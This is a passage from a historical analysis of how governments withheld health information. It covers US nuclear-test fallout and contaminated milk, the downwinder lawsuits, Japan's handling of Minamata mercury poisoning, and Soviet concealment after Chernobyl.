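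By about 1954, US officials had good reason to warn parents about fallout in milk. In 1953, government researchers at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington state, had found iodine-131 in sheep's milk, and the next year a dairy research journal warned that contaminated milk could endanger people who drank it. In 1955, scientists told a United Nations conference that the permitted level of iodine-131 in air was about ten thousand times too high to keep grazing animals safe. There is weaker evidence that officials understood the danger from milk during the tests of 1951 and 1952. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Exposure of the American People to Iodine-131 from Nevada Nuclear-Bomb Tests* (1999) notes that scientists in the 1950s did not fully recognise the health effects of iodine-131. Officials could still have advised parents to be careful without being certain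 of the harm.

The Commission also resisted evidence from its own staff. In 1962 its Fallout Studies Branch calculated that children in St George might have received 120 to 440 rad to the thyroid from the Harry test. Ortmeyer and Makhijani write that the Commission tried to suppress the branch's report, then released it with a warning to treat its conclusions with "considerable reservation".

### Film makers and milk drinkers

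The Atomic Energy Commission did warn photographic companies about fallout. A month after the first atomic test in July 1945, Eastman Kodak's customers complained of fogged X-ray film. A company physicist traced the fault to packing material from Indiana, over a thousand miles from the explosion, and correctly guessed that an atomic explosion had contaminated it. In January 1951, after the first Nevada test, radiation readings at Kodak's headquarters in Rochester, New York, rose to 25 times the normal level when it snowed. Kodak threatened to sue, and the Commission agreed to tell the company in advance about future tests and where the fallout would probably go.

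Eisenbud (1954), who headed the Commission's health and safety laboratory in New York, described how this worked in an internal memo, *Cooperation with the Photographic Industry*. He reported that during the 1953 tests his staff spoke to the Weather Bureau and the film makers' trade association every day, including weekends, for several days after each explosion. They passed on the predicted path of the cloud and the areas where wet or dry fallout would probably land. Kodak put its measurable losses since 1951 at $276,701.

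By May 1954 the industry was complaining that the service had got worse. Nobody had told one company that the tests were about to end, so it began a production run just before a late warning of contaminated rain. Eisenbud thought the complaint was justified and suggested a meeting in Washington to agree on what the companies needed. The warnings continued for years. A later head of the trade association told the Las Vegas Sun (*Study's slow release may mean more thyroid cases*) that officials used to call after any release of radiation, including from foreign tests, so that companies could wait a few months before using affected materials.

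Parents could have used the same forecasts in much the same way, by switching to powdered or tinned milk for a few weeks, but they received neither the forecasts nor the advice. This need not mean that officials valued film above children, because the Commission was responding to the people who could cause it trouble. Kodak could measure its losses, prove where they came from and sue, whereas a thyroid cancer appears years later and looks like any other.

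The usual defence of not intervening was that precautions might do more harm than good. In 1962, after Utah and Minnesota had kept contaminated milk off the market, the Federal Radiation Council, which set national radiation standards, said that such measures could have "a net adverse rather than favorable effect". Its chairman argued in 1969 that diverting milk would have caused malnutrition. But dairies could have turned the milk into powder or cheese and stored it until the radioactive iodine decayed, so his objection would be fair only to dumping milk without replacing it.

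### The sheep of 1953

In the spring of 1953, ranchers were moving their sheep across the range north-east of the test site when the animals began to die. The ranchers lost more than 4,000 ewes and lambs, many with sores on their faces and ears. Three of the vets who first examined the animals suspected radiation. Government investigators blamed cold weather, poor feeding and disease, and the ranchers sued.

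In *Bulloch v. United States* (1956), the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah dismissed the ranchers' claim that fallout had harmed their sheep, but agreed with them in part on the law. Judge A. Sherman Christensen held that officials had a duty to find out who was in the path of dangerous fallout and give them "timely warning". He found that they had not tried to locate the sheep and had given no warning. He rejected the claim because of the evidence about the sheep. Two of the three vets had come to doubt their first opinions, and leading experts testified that the radiation had been far too weak to hurt the flocks. The horses, dogs and herders travelling with the sheep had suffered no visible effects. Christensen did not make the ranchers pay the government's costs, because the case had "needed trying".

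The experts' evidence later looked less reliable. In 1979 Harold Knapp, the scientist behind the Commission's 1962 report on milk, calculated that fallout eaten with the grass could have given the sheep a fatal dose to the gut. The herders did not eat the grass, which would explain why they were unharmed. In 1982 Christensen reopened the case he had decided in 1956 and ruled that the government had committed fraud on the court by withholding evidence and misleading him. The appeals court overturned this ruling, so the ranchers never received compensation.

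Intermountain Histories' *Bullock v. United States* reports that rancher Kern Bulloch's wife wrote that a Commission lawyer had privately admitted the truth to her husband. The lawyer supposedly said the agency could never acknowledge it because every woman who had lost a baby would then sue. This is a second-hand recollection from an interested party, and the radiation doses are better evidence of what killed the sheep. But the Commission's 1947 memo on human experiments shows that its officials did consider lawsuits when deciding what to keep secret.

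### The National Cancer Institute's estimate

In 1983, Congress ordered a study of Americans' doses of iodine-131. The National Cancer Institute published the results fourteen years later. The institute's director, Richard Klausner, explained the method to a Senate subcommittee in *Estimated Exposures and Thyroid Doses Received by the American People from Iodine-131* (1997).

The institute started with old measurements of radioactive dust collected on sticky film at fewer than 100 places around the country. Scientists estimated how much of the dust was iodine-131, then used weather and rainfall records to calculate how much iodine had fallen on each of 3,094 counties. They combined this with data on grazing, dairy production and milk drinking to estimate doses for 13 age groups, distinguishing people who drank shop milk from those who kept a backyard cow.

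The roughly 160 million people then living in the country received an average thyroid dose of about 2 rad, and a large part of the population under 20 received an average of about 10 rad. The 10 rad figure, a total over several years, is more than half the highest dose officials measured in any child after Windscale. Klausner said the averages could be wrong by a factor of three or more, and individual estimates by more than that.

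In a separate analysis, the institute estimated that the fallout would eventually cause 49,000 additional thyroid cancers, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000. The estimate assumes that even the smallest dose carries some risk, which scientists dispute. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reviewed the work at the government's request and found the methods generally reasonable. But cancer records showed little sign of a widespread increase, so the reviewers thought the true number probably lay in the lower part of the range.

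A moderate increase in thyroid cancers would be hard to detect, because children of that period could expect to develop some 500,000 of them anyway, as Klausner noted in CancerNetwork's *Children run greatest cancer risk nuclear tests*. Ninety per cent of patients with the type linked to radiation are alive thirty years after diagnosis, though many need treatment for life.

The study itself led to a dispute over secrecy. Ortmeyer and Makhijani pointed out that children had received 15 to 70 times the dose reported to Congress in 1959, and that the institute had withheld its preliminary results for about four years. Klausner answered that the doses were consistent with 1960s estimates for children, and that his staff had presented their work at open meetings and published preliminary findings from 1990 onwards. These accounts are compatible, because specialists could find the higher doses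 in technical reports while the public was still hearing the lower ones.

The critics' further claim, that earlier publication might have saved lives by getting people screened for cancer, is weaker. The reviewers found no direct evidence that screening people without symptoms improves survival, and warned that it would lead to unnecessary surgery for some of them. A warning about fresh milk in the 1950s would have been far more useful.

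### The downwinders in court and in Congress

By the late 1970s, people who had lived in the path of the fallout, known as downwinders, had filed hundreds of claims against the government. A federal task force concluded that fallout had probably killed or sickened a few people, and that the government should take responsibility for those cases. The White House then disbanded the task force, according to Susan Stranaham, a journalist who followed the litigation.

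The main lawsuit, *Allen v. United States* (1984), combined the claims of 1,192 people. After a three-month trial with 98 witnesses, the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah decided 24 of the claims as test cases. Judge Bruce Jenkins could not tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other, so he asked whether fallout was more likely than not to have caused each victim's cancer. He ruled for the families of ten victims, including Sheldon Nisson, and against the rest.

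In 1987 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit threw out the judgments without deciding whether the tests had caused any cancers. American law lets people sue the federal government for negligence, but not over a "discretionary function", meaning a decision that involves policy judgement. The court held that the Commission's plans for monitoring fallout and informing the public were such decisions. It agreed that the government could probably have made better plans, but said this did not make the government liable.

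The downwinders might have won by proving that officials had broken a specific rule, such as an order to warn a town, but they could not, because the plans contained few such orders. The doctrine therefore gave an agency more protection if it had made fewer specific commitments to the public. Judge Monroe McKay reluctantly agreed with the result but complained that "the king can do no wrong" was still the rule. He said that only Congress could help the victims.

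Congress agreed to compensate downwinders in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, and apologised to them on behalf of the nation. Downwinders could claim $50,000 if they had lived in certain counties of Utah, Nevada or Arizona during the tests and later developed one of the listed diseases. They did not have to prove that fallout was the cause, a question that had taken up much of the Allen trial. The law also covered uranium miners and people who had taken part in the tests. By the time it lapsed in June 2024, the government had paid about $2.6 billion to about 40,000 claimants.

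The Senate had voted that March to extend and widen the law, but the House never took up the bill. Congress revived the scheme in July 2025 in a large budget law. The new law doubled the payment to downwinders to $100,000 and extended eligibility to people throughout Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, including those who had lived downwind of the first atomic test in 1945. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply. The law still excludes downwinders in Montana, although the National Cancer Institute had found some of the country's highest radiation doses there.

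### Which secrets would have helped an adversary?

Some of the information did need protection. Debris from a bomb can reveal how it works, and the United States had detected the first Soviet test, in 1949, from radioactive dust in the air. Advance notice of a test could have helped Soviet agents prepare to collect samples. The Commission was careful about sharing test dates even with the manufacturers of photographic film, who sometimes lost money as a result.

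Knowing which Utah farms had iodine-131 in their milk, however, would have told a Soviet physicist almost nothing about a particular weapon, because every fission bomb produces that isotope. The explosions were not secret either, since people could see the flashes from Las Vegas and the Commission announced many of the tests. The Commission also seems not to have regarded its fallout forecasts as very sensitive. According to Eisenbud, secret material went only to a committee of industry scientists with security clearance, but his staff gave the predicted areas of fallout to the secretary of the trade association, who received lower-grade information.

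Windscale is a harder case. The pile also made polonium, which Britain used to trigger its bombs, and the fire released some of it. Naming the polonium would have revealed something about British weapons, but it was also a radioactive poison that local people had breathed. Officials could still have protected people by acting on the polonium without explaining why it was there. Most of Penney's findings posed no such conflict between secrecy and safety. The Soviet Union had run its own plutonium reactors since 1948 and would have gained little from learning that a manual was missing.

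A broader version of the security defence is that frightened voters might have stopped the tests. That fear was reasonable during an arms race, and the appeals court observed that officials had weighed public safety against what they saw as a national necessity. But the Commission could have reduced the danger without ending the tests. Its own 1954 report suggested holding them in late autumn, when less rain would bring fallout down, a suggestion the Commission largely ignored. Warning people about milk might not have caused an uproar either. After the British ban, Macmillan praised the "absence of alarm" around Windscale. He had an interest in saying so, and people accept a single accident more easily than years of explosions, but the wider nuclear programme survived both the fire and the public disposal of three million litres of milk.

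Macmillan could claim that his silence had served national security more directly. Congress changed the law, and in July 1958 Britain and the United States signed an agreement that gave British scientists access to American weapon designs. Nobody knows whether publishing Penney's report would have prevented the agreement. American atomic officials already knew some of its findings and did not abandon the deal. If the silence made a difference, it was because it kept the full findings from the members of Congress who had to vote on the deal.

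## What happened when Japan protected a growing chemical industry?

Minamata disease is a form of mercury poisoning that struck people who ate fish from the Shiranui Sea, in south-west Japan. The mercury came from a factory in the town of Minamata owned by Chisso, one of the country's leading chemical companies. A doctor reported the first patients on 1 May 1956, and by November researchers at Kumamoto University had traced the disease to fish and suspected the factory. The government did not acknowledge the cause until 26 September 1968. Unlike the British and American officials who hid the dangers of nuclear weapons programmes, Japanese officials had no military secret to keep, and newspapers printed much of the evidence as it emerged. The officials were protecting an industry they thought the country's growth depended on, mostly by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion that mercury from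 the factory was causing the disease.

### How the mercury reached people

From 1932 Chisso made acetaldehyde, which is used to make acetic acid and plastics, by reacting acetylene gas with water, using inorganic mercury as a catalyst to speed up the reaction. A side reaction turned a little of the mercury into methylmercury, an organic compound, which flowed into Minamata Bay with the factory's waste water. In 1951 the engineers replaced the manganese in the mixture with iron, which seems to have produced more methylmercury per tonne of acetaldehyde. Acetaldehyde output also grew fivefold between 1955 and 1960. The European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, a history highly critical of the government, cites an estimate that the discharge of methylmercury rose more than eightfold between 1951 and 1959.

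Small sea creatures absorbed the methylmercury, and it became more concentrated in the fish that ate them. In people it passes from the gut into the blood and then the brain, where it destroys nerve cells. Patients lost feeling in their hands and feet, staggered, slurred their words and could see only straight ahead. Some had convulsions, lost consciousness and died. The local cats, which ate a lot of fish, had fallen ill first. In August 1954 a newspaper reported that one fishing village had a problem with mice because its cats had died out.

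Methylmercury also crosses the placenta, which doctors then thought no poison could do. In 1961 Masazumi Harada, a doctor who later co-wrote the European history, met two young brothers with identical symptoms. Their mother said that doctors had diagnosed cerebral palsy in the younger boy because he had never eaten fish. She believed, correctly, that he had absorbed the mercury she ate while pregnant. In the three most contaminated areas, 13 of the 188 children born between 1955 and 1958 (about 7 per cent) had severe symptoms resembling cerebral palsy, compared with less than 1 per cent in Japan as a whole.

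### Why acetaldehyde mattered

Japan had run a trade deficit since the war, and exports of plastic goods were helping to reduce it. Plastics manufacturers needed octanol, which Japan had to import until Chisso began making it from acetaldehyde in 1952. By 1959 the Minamata factory supplied 85 per cent of the country's octanol. It also employed about a fifth of Minamata's workers and paid half of the town's local taxes. Hikoshichi Hashimoto, the engineer who had developed the acetaldehyde process, served four terms as mayor.

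In the late 1950s, officials at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry demanded every week that the government's water quality section never ban Chisso's discharge. They argued that stopping such a big company would end economic growth, and added, "Never stop it!" The European Environment Agency takes this account from a study group that a state research institute convened in 1997, so it does not rest only on the victims' word. The ministry directed industrial policy but also had the legal power to make Chisso clean up its waste water, which gave it a dual mandate.

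The motive for official silence is usually hard to establish, but in this case the Japanese government has admitted it. *Lessons from Minamata Disease and Mercury Management in Japan*, published by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, attributes the failure to stop the poisoning to the factory's importance for local jobs and taxes, and to fears that action would harm national growth.

Contrary to these fears, Japan could have protected the fishermen and kept the factory running. In 1966 Chisso began recirculating its waste water inside the plant, which stopped the discharge while production continued. The ministry published a comparison from 1991 that put the cost of pollution control at 123 million yen a year and the damage around Minamata Bay at 12.6 billion, about a hundred times as much. The comparison is rough because it treats Chisso's spending on pollution control as the cost of preventing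 the disaster, but prevention could have cost several times more and still been far cheaper than the damage.

### Why nobody banned the fish

Doctors at first suspected an infection, moved the patients to an isolation ward and had their homes sprayed with disinfectant. The university's researchers then mapped the cases and found that the disease did not spread from person to person. It affected fishing families, and those who ate more fish from the bay ran a higher risk. By January 1957 doctors had identified 54 patients, 17 of whom had died. In March a health ministry team also linked the disease to the fish and recommended a full investigation of the factory.

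The Food Sanitation Act allowed officials to ban the sale of poisonous food. Shizuoka Prefecture had used the law in 1950 against poisonous shellfish without knowing what the poison was. In August 1957, Kumamoto Prefecture, which governed Minamata, asked the health ministry whether it could do the same. The ministry replied that the prefecture could not, because nobody had clearly shown that every fish and shellfish in the area was poisonous. In the same letter, the ministry told the prefecture to keep warning people not to eat them.

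Hardly any food poisoning outbreak could meet this standard. The warning also did little for poor fishermen, who had no other way to make a living. A lawyer later asked the official who had recommended the refusal why he went beyond the law to import vaccine during a polio outbreak but would not use the law at Minamata. He answered that "Chisso never existed behind the polio outbreak".

In July 1958 the health ministry told other ministries and local governments that waste from Chisso's factory had contaminated the fish. The industry ministry wanted the health ministry to avoid any definite statement until someone had identified the poison. That September Chisso moved the waste outlet from the bay to the mouth of the Minamata River. Hajime Hosokawa, the director of the company's hospital, objected that if people near the river fell ill, it would prove the waste was to blame. New patients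 began to appear there the following March, and the disease then spread to villages along the coast.

### The events of late 1959

On 22 July 1959 the Kumamoto researchers announced that the poison was probably organic mercury. The patients' symptoms matched those in a 1940 report on methylmercury poisoning in Britain, and cats fed organic mercury developed the same illness. The researchers had also found that mercury levels in the bay fell with distance from the factory.

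Meanwhile, Hosokawa was feeding cat number 400 food mixed with waste water from the acetaldehyde process. On 7 October, after 78 days, the cat developed Minamata disease. Company managers kept the result secret and in November told him to stop the experiments, according to the National Institute for Minamata Disease's *Determination of the cause of Minamata disease*. There is no sign that officials knew of the result. In 1962 a photographer, Shisei Kuwabara, and an engineering student, Jun Ui, found a note of the experiments in a company doctor's room, and Kuwabara photographed it while the doctor was out. Hosokawa confirmed the result in court from his hospital bed in 1970, a few months before he died.

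The government's own silence is clearest in three days of November. On the 11th, an industry ministry representative told a meeting of several ministries that the industry ministry could not accept the factory as the source. On the 12th, the health ministry's expert panel reported that organic mercury had caused the disease, but did not mention Chisso. A health official had told the panel's representative not to name the factory, because nobody had "scientifically" proved the link. On the 13th, the health ministry dissolved the panel without ever giving an official reason. A council under the Economic Planning Agency took over the investigation, and *An Examination of "Minamata Disease General Investigation and Research Liaison Council"* (2010) describes how the council made the organic mercury theory look uncertain.

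The industry ministry ordered Chisso to close the river outlet and to install a treatment plant by the end of the year. The plant opened in December, and press coverage led residents to expect the poisoning to stop. The plant could not remove methylmercury, and Chisso gave the university's researchers a fake sample of the treated water. Officials may have been fooled too, but only until February 1960, when Leonard Kurland, an American government scientist who had examined patients in Minamata, said the plant did not remove the harmful substance.

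On 30 December 1959, less than two weeks after Chisso completed the plant, patients' families accepted "sympathy money" from the company. Chisso paid 300,000 yen for each death and 100,000 yen a year to each surviving adult. In return, the families gave up any further claim, even if the factory later turned out to be the cause. A court struck down the agreement in 1973, but at the time it helped persuade most people that the affair was over.

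### Fishermen's hair and other unused evidence

In 1960 a prefectural laboratory measured the mercury in the hair of 1,645 healthy fishermen around the Shiranui Sea. The median was 30 parts per million among those in Minamata, compared with 2.1 among residents of Kumamoto city, and the highest reading was 920. Officials had often left the public to infer a general danger, but here they withheld the fishermen's own test results, and nobody checked on the men's health afterwards. The investigators asked for follow-up studies, but the prefecture ended the survey in 1962.

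Meanwhile, a committee funded mainly by Chisso promoted other explanations, including chemicals called amines in rotten fish. Kumamoto's medical school at first refused to join, but after changing its dean, it joined and accepted the money. Even so, in August 1962 one of its professors, Katsuro Irukayama, extracted methylmercury from the sludge of the acetaldehyde process. The company's own laboratory had already found it in the waste water but did not disclose it. Government agencies did no further research on the disease in Minamata until 1968.

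### Was the cause still in dispute?

The government has defended its inaction by arguing that scientists did not yet know enough. In a statement reproduced in the National Institute for Minamata Disease's *Lest we should repeat the tragedy of Minamata disease* (1999), the prime minister in 1995 expressed regret for the delay but said that governments had made "every possible effort that could have been made at each given time".

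The cause of the disease was in real dispute in 1959. The factory used inorganic mercury, the patients seemed to have organic mercury poisoning, and nobody outside the company could show how one became the other. No laboratory could yet measure organic mercury accurately. The university's researchers had earlier suspected manganese, selenium and thallium, and were now looking at the wrong part of the factory because Chisso had not told them about acetaldehyde. Other factories used the same process, and no similar patients had appeared near them. This last objection was scientifically fair, and an industry official could have sincerely believed it.

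Chisso made more acetaldehyde than anyone else, its modified process produced more methylmercury per tonne, and salt in its water supply helped the methylmercury escape into the waste. Officials could have looked for mercury near the other factories instead of treating the absence of known patients there as proof. Chemists had reported in 1921 that the reaction could produce organic mercury, and a Chisso researcher had shown it again in 1951.

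Officials did not need to identify the poison to stop people eating it. Tsuda, Yorifuji and Harada (2011), in *Environmental Health Research Implications of Methylmercury*, point out that knowing the source and the route is enough for prevention, and that investigators had identified contaminated seafood three years before they identified mercury. The chemistry was still being disputed in 2020, when chemists who tested the remains of one cat from 1959 proposed that a different mercury compound had caused the disease. *Health Effects of Methylmercury in Coastal Areas of the Yatsushiro Sea* rejects the idea on strong evidence, but either compound would have been a reason to ban the fish. Until the summer of 1959, doubt about the chemistry was a respectable reason not to shut down one particular process, but it was never a good reason to leave the fish on sale.

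### The second outbreak

In 1965 doctors found the same disease along the Agano River in Niigata, across Japan's main island from Tokyo. The source was an acetaldehyde factory owned by Showa Denko, the second-largest producer. Before this outbreak, the industry ministry had asked why nobody fell ill near similar factories. The disease affected more than 1,500 people, and cats had again gone mad first.

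Michio Hashimoto, who chaired the 1997 study group, described Niigata as the most notable result of the government's delay. If the government had named the acetaldehyde process in 1959, every company using that process would have had reason to test its waste. Showa Denko might not have done so, since it blamed farm chemicals even after the Niigata outbreak. But the delay let other factories carry on as before. Ui, writing for the United Nations University, thought that without a second outbreak nobody would have bothered to look for the cause of the first.

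A health ministry team blamed Showa Denko's waste in April 1967, and the victims sued the same year. The government accepted the cause of both outbreaks in September 1968, two years before Parliament passed strict pollution laws. The admission did not reduce either company's production, because Chisso had stopped making acetaldehyde in May 1968 and Showa Denko had stopped before doctors discovered the Niigata patients.

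Officials found the truth easier to admit once it no longer threatened a working factory, but there is little evidence that they had deliberately waited for the chemical industry's move from coal to oil to make the old process obsolete. Yahagi (2001) found that Chisso had no plan in 1959 to scrap its acetaldehyde plant, and that it kept the plant running even after its oil-based factories were complete. The Niigata investigation and lawsuit also put the government under pressure to take a position.

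### How many people were poisoned?

By 2004 the government had certified 2,955 patients across both outbreaks, of whom 1,784 had died, according to ENN's *Japan's Top Court Orders Government to Pay Minamata Mercury Poisoning Victims*. Certification entitles a patient to full compensation, but under rules from 1977, applicants generally need numbness in all four limbs and at least one more severe symptom, such as loss of coordination or a narrowed field of vision. Ekino et al. (2007) reported that about 17,000 people around Minamata had applied and 2,264, roughly one in eight, had succeeded.

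Many more people have received smaller payments without certification. About 10,000 accepted 2.6 million yen each under a 1995 settlement, according to Yoshinaga and McCormack in *Minamata*. After a 2009 relief law offered help to others, more than 40,000 applied in 13 months, The Japan Times reported in *Minamata resolution still elusive* (2011). Some of these applicants may have had other illnesses, since numbness has many causes. But officials never examined everyone who had eaten the fish, although the Food Sanitation Act required it, so nobody can now reliably tell which applicants had mercury poisoning. *Survey of the Extent of the Persisting Effects of Methylmercury Pollution* puts the number of people possibly exposed at about 500,000.

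### The state in court

Courts held Showa Denko liable in 1971 and Chisso in 1973, but the state resisted liability for another three decades. Most plaintiffs dropped their claims against it in the settlement of 1995. One group, who had moved from Minamata to the Osaka region, continued a suit they had filed in 1982, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour on 15 October 2004.

*Xs v. Japan and Kumamoto Prefecture*, a digest of the ruling in a Waseda University law journal, explains why the state's failure to act was illegal from January 1960. By the end of November 1959, the state knew that many people were ill or dead. It could have recognised that organic mercury from Chisso's factory was very probably the cause, and measured the mercury in the waste water. It therefore had grounds to set a limit under two existing water pollution laws, and the industry minister could have ordered Chisso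 to meet it by the end of December.

The American appeals court that rejected the Nevada downwinders' claims had protected officials whose decisions involved policy judgement. Japan's Supreme Court also allowed officials discretion, but held that they broke the law if failing to use their powers was grossly unreasonable in the circumstances. The ruling was still fairly generous to the government, because it held the government liable only from the end of 1959 and so excused the refusal to ban fish in 1957. Eight of the 45 plaintiffs lost because they had left the area before 1960. The other 37 shared 71.5 million yen, according to The Japan Times' *State to blame for Minamata disease*.

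The environment minister apologised to the plaintiffs that day, then left the room. According to *A Minamata Verdict and an Administrative Travesty*, her officials told the plaintiffs that the ruling had nothing to do with the certification rules and that they would not change the rules. In 2013 the Supreme Court for the first time recognised a patient whom the authorities had refused to certify, according to Japan Press Weekly (2013). The rules stayed in place, and people left out of the relief schemes kept suing.

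Court rulings have been mixed. In September 2023 the Osaka District Court recognised all 128 plaintiffs as Minamata disease patients. The state appealed, and Kono's *State Appeals in Minamata Lawsuit* (2023) reports that the environment ministry called the court's reasoning "not science". Chisso had once dismissed the fishermen's complaints in much the same way, but the ministry had a better argument, because evidence about a whole population cannot easily show why one elderly person has numb hands. In March 2024 a court in Kumamoto rejected the claims of all 144 plaintiffs. It did not accept that 119 of them had the disease and held that the other 25 had sued too late. A court in Niigata ordered Showa Denko's successor to pay 26 people but cleared the state, saying it could not have foreseen the poisoning there. The Tokyo High Court held a hearing in the Niigata appeal on 20 October 2026,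 according to *Early Relief for Minamata Victims* (2026) in the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata.

Opposition parties introduced bills for wider relief in June 2025 and July 2026, and both lapsed without a vote. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Constitutional Democrats Approve New Minamata Relief Bill* (2026) reports that the largest of the sponsoring parties approved another bill in November 2026. The 2009 law had also required the government to promptly study the health of people along the Shiranui Sea. By April 2026, the youngest people whom the factory could have poisoned before birth were approaching sixty. The environment ministry was then planning to begin the first such health survey as early as that year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Minamata Disease Survey as Early as This Year* (2026).

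## What happened when officials held back information during reactor accidents?

During the reactor accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, officials withheld information that nearby residents needed, partly because they feared panic. Residents may have only hours after a reactor accident to decide whether to leave and which way to go, whereas mercury, fallout and infected beef harmed people over years. Silence before the accidents made those decisions harder. Soviet designers had known for more than two years about a dangerous fault that the reactor's operators did not understand. The Japanese authorities had assured the public for decades that a severe accident could not happen, and had barely planned for one.

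### The control rods at Chernobyl

The Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine had four RBMK reactors. Operators controlled them with rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep a nuclear chain reaction going. In an emergency, they could insert all the rods into the core at once to stop the reaction.

Most of these rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When operators raised a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so when the rod came down and the graphite pushed the water out, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin by increasing the power, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

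Engineers discovered the fault in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a review of the causes by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reports that the chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the fault and said he would correct the design and limit how many rods staff could withdraw completely. He did neither, and "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many of those who knew seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, thought the designers had never calculated how bad the consequences could be.

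The rod fault is therefore more a case of neglect than concealment, since the plants were warned. Officials were more secretive about an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975. They blamed it on a badly made fuel channel, but a commission that reviewed the design the next year recorded the need for a faster shutdown system, which suggests that its members knew the design was at fault. Nobody told the people who ran RBMK plants. At Chernobyl itself, officials covered up a release of radiation in 1982 through measures that a KGB report, quoted by Rappler, described as intended "to prevent panic and provocative rumors".

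Early on 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down after a power cut. They had withdrawn almost all the control rods. The rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and a calculation after the accident put the actual figure at 8. The equipment that calculated this figure stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took at least ten minutes to produce a result. The operators thought the minimum was only meant to keep the power even across the core. They did not know that with so few rods in place, any extra steam would speed up the reaction.

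The Chernobyl operators pressed the emergency button at 1:23:40. Three seconds later, alarms showed the power surging, and the reactor soon exploded. The IAEA's advisers could not be certain what started the surge, but thought the control rods had probably played a decisive part. They also criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. That criticism is fair, but the operators did not know how large a risk they were taking.

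### The evacuation of Pripyat

The plant's workers lived in Pripyat, a new city a few kilometres away. According to Higginbotham's *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*, the plant's director sent his superiors a report that greatly understated the radiation. The first official report to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, then said that nobody needed to leave the city. That report is in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a National Security Archive collection of government papers. The collection also includes a secret letter to the party leadership from a man named Gubarev, who wrote that the radiation situation in Pripyat had been clear "within an hour", that there had been no evacuation plan, and that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

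At eight that evening the Ukrainian government secretly ordered preparations for an evacuation using 1,125 buses. *From the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov*, kept by a Politburo member, records that Moscow learned during the night that the reactor was damaged and that radioactivity was rising sharply. The evacuation began the next afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion. The director's false report and the lack of a plan were among the causes of the delay, and Moscow's leaders seem to have acted fairly quickly once they knew the truth. But local officials did not need Moscow to tell them that people should stay indoors. In his first address to the nation, on 14 May, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said that residents had left within hours, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Chernobyl Timeline*.

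The rest of the world learned of the accident from Sweden. Jensen and Lindhe describe in *Monitoring the fallout* how staff at the Forsmark nuclear plant found radioactivity on people passing through a monitor on the morning of 28 April. The Swedish embassy in Moscow asked Soviet officials whether there had been an accident, and they denied it, according to the Kyiv Post. Time magazine reported that the denials lasted six hours. At nine that evening, a television newsreader read a four-sentence statement that confirmed an accident had damaged a reactor but did not mention radiation and gave no instructions.

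People were alarmed despite the silence. By 30 April, police informers in Ukrainian cities were reporting talk of up to 600 deaths, although the explosion had killed two people on the first day. A taxi driver in Kiev told people that the river Dnieper was completely contaminated. He was exaggerating, but a secret report shows that radioactive water did reach the city that day. Without official figures, residents could not tell which rumours were partly true.

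As in Nevada, iodine-131 caused much of the avoidable harm, because many Soviet families kept drinking contaminated milk. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who were under 18 and living in the affected parts of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia at the time of the accident. The accident caused many of these cancers, but not all, and few of the patients had died by then.

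Officials also hid the effects on health. On 21 May the Soviet health ministry told Ukrainian doctors not to mention radiation in the records of patients who had been exposed to it but did not have acute radiation sickness. The doctors were to diagnose "vascular dystonia", a nervous complaint, instead. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of parliament who copied the Politburo's secret papers in 1991, also found that the ministry had raised the permitted dose for the population tenfold on 8 May. She believes this is why hospitals soon began sending patients home. The new limit may have contributed to the discharges, but only 345 of the 10,198 people in hospital on 12 May had symptoms of radiation sickness, so doctors could have discharged many of the others for ordinary reasons.

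### What Soviet scientists told the world

In July 1986 the head of the government's Chernobyl investigation, Boris Shcherbina, told the Politburo that the staff had broken rules but that RBMK reactors were also "potentially dangerous" by design. According to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), he wanted the country to stop building them. The next day officials circulated a list of 26 accident-related topics that had to stay secret, the first of which was "the true reasons for the accident".

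A month later Soviet scientists presented their findings to foreign experts in Vienna. They blamed an extremely unlikely series of violations by the operators and left out the fault in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible and repeated it in their first report. Foreign analysts then had trouble reproducing the power surge from the Soviet data and suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. That July a court convicted six plant officials. The advisers revised their report in 1992 and concluded that several of the supposed violations had not broken any rule.

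The Vienna account was more deceptive than the British assurances about beef because the scientists gave a detailed explanation that omitted a cause their government already knew about. People went to prison while that explanation was still official. The secrecy protected the designers and the reputation of Soviet technology, but it did not stop engineers from making other reactors safer. Within seven weeks of the explosion, Soviet officials announced changes to the remaining RBMKs, including a rule that kept most rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core.

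The Soviet emphasis on human error at Chernobyl also suited the nuclear industry abroad. Western spokesmen told an anxious public that such an accident could not happen in their countries. They pointed to real differences in design, but also blamed human error, as the Soviets had, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

### The SPEEDI forecasts

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted. That evening the government ordered everyone within 3 km to leave, and by the following evening it had extended the order to 20 km. Four days after the earthquake it told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors.

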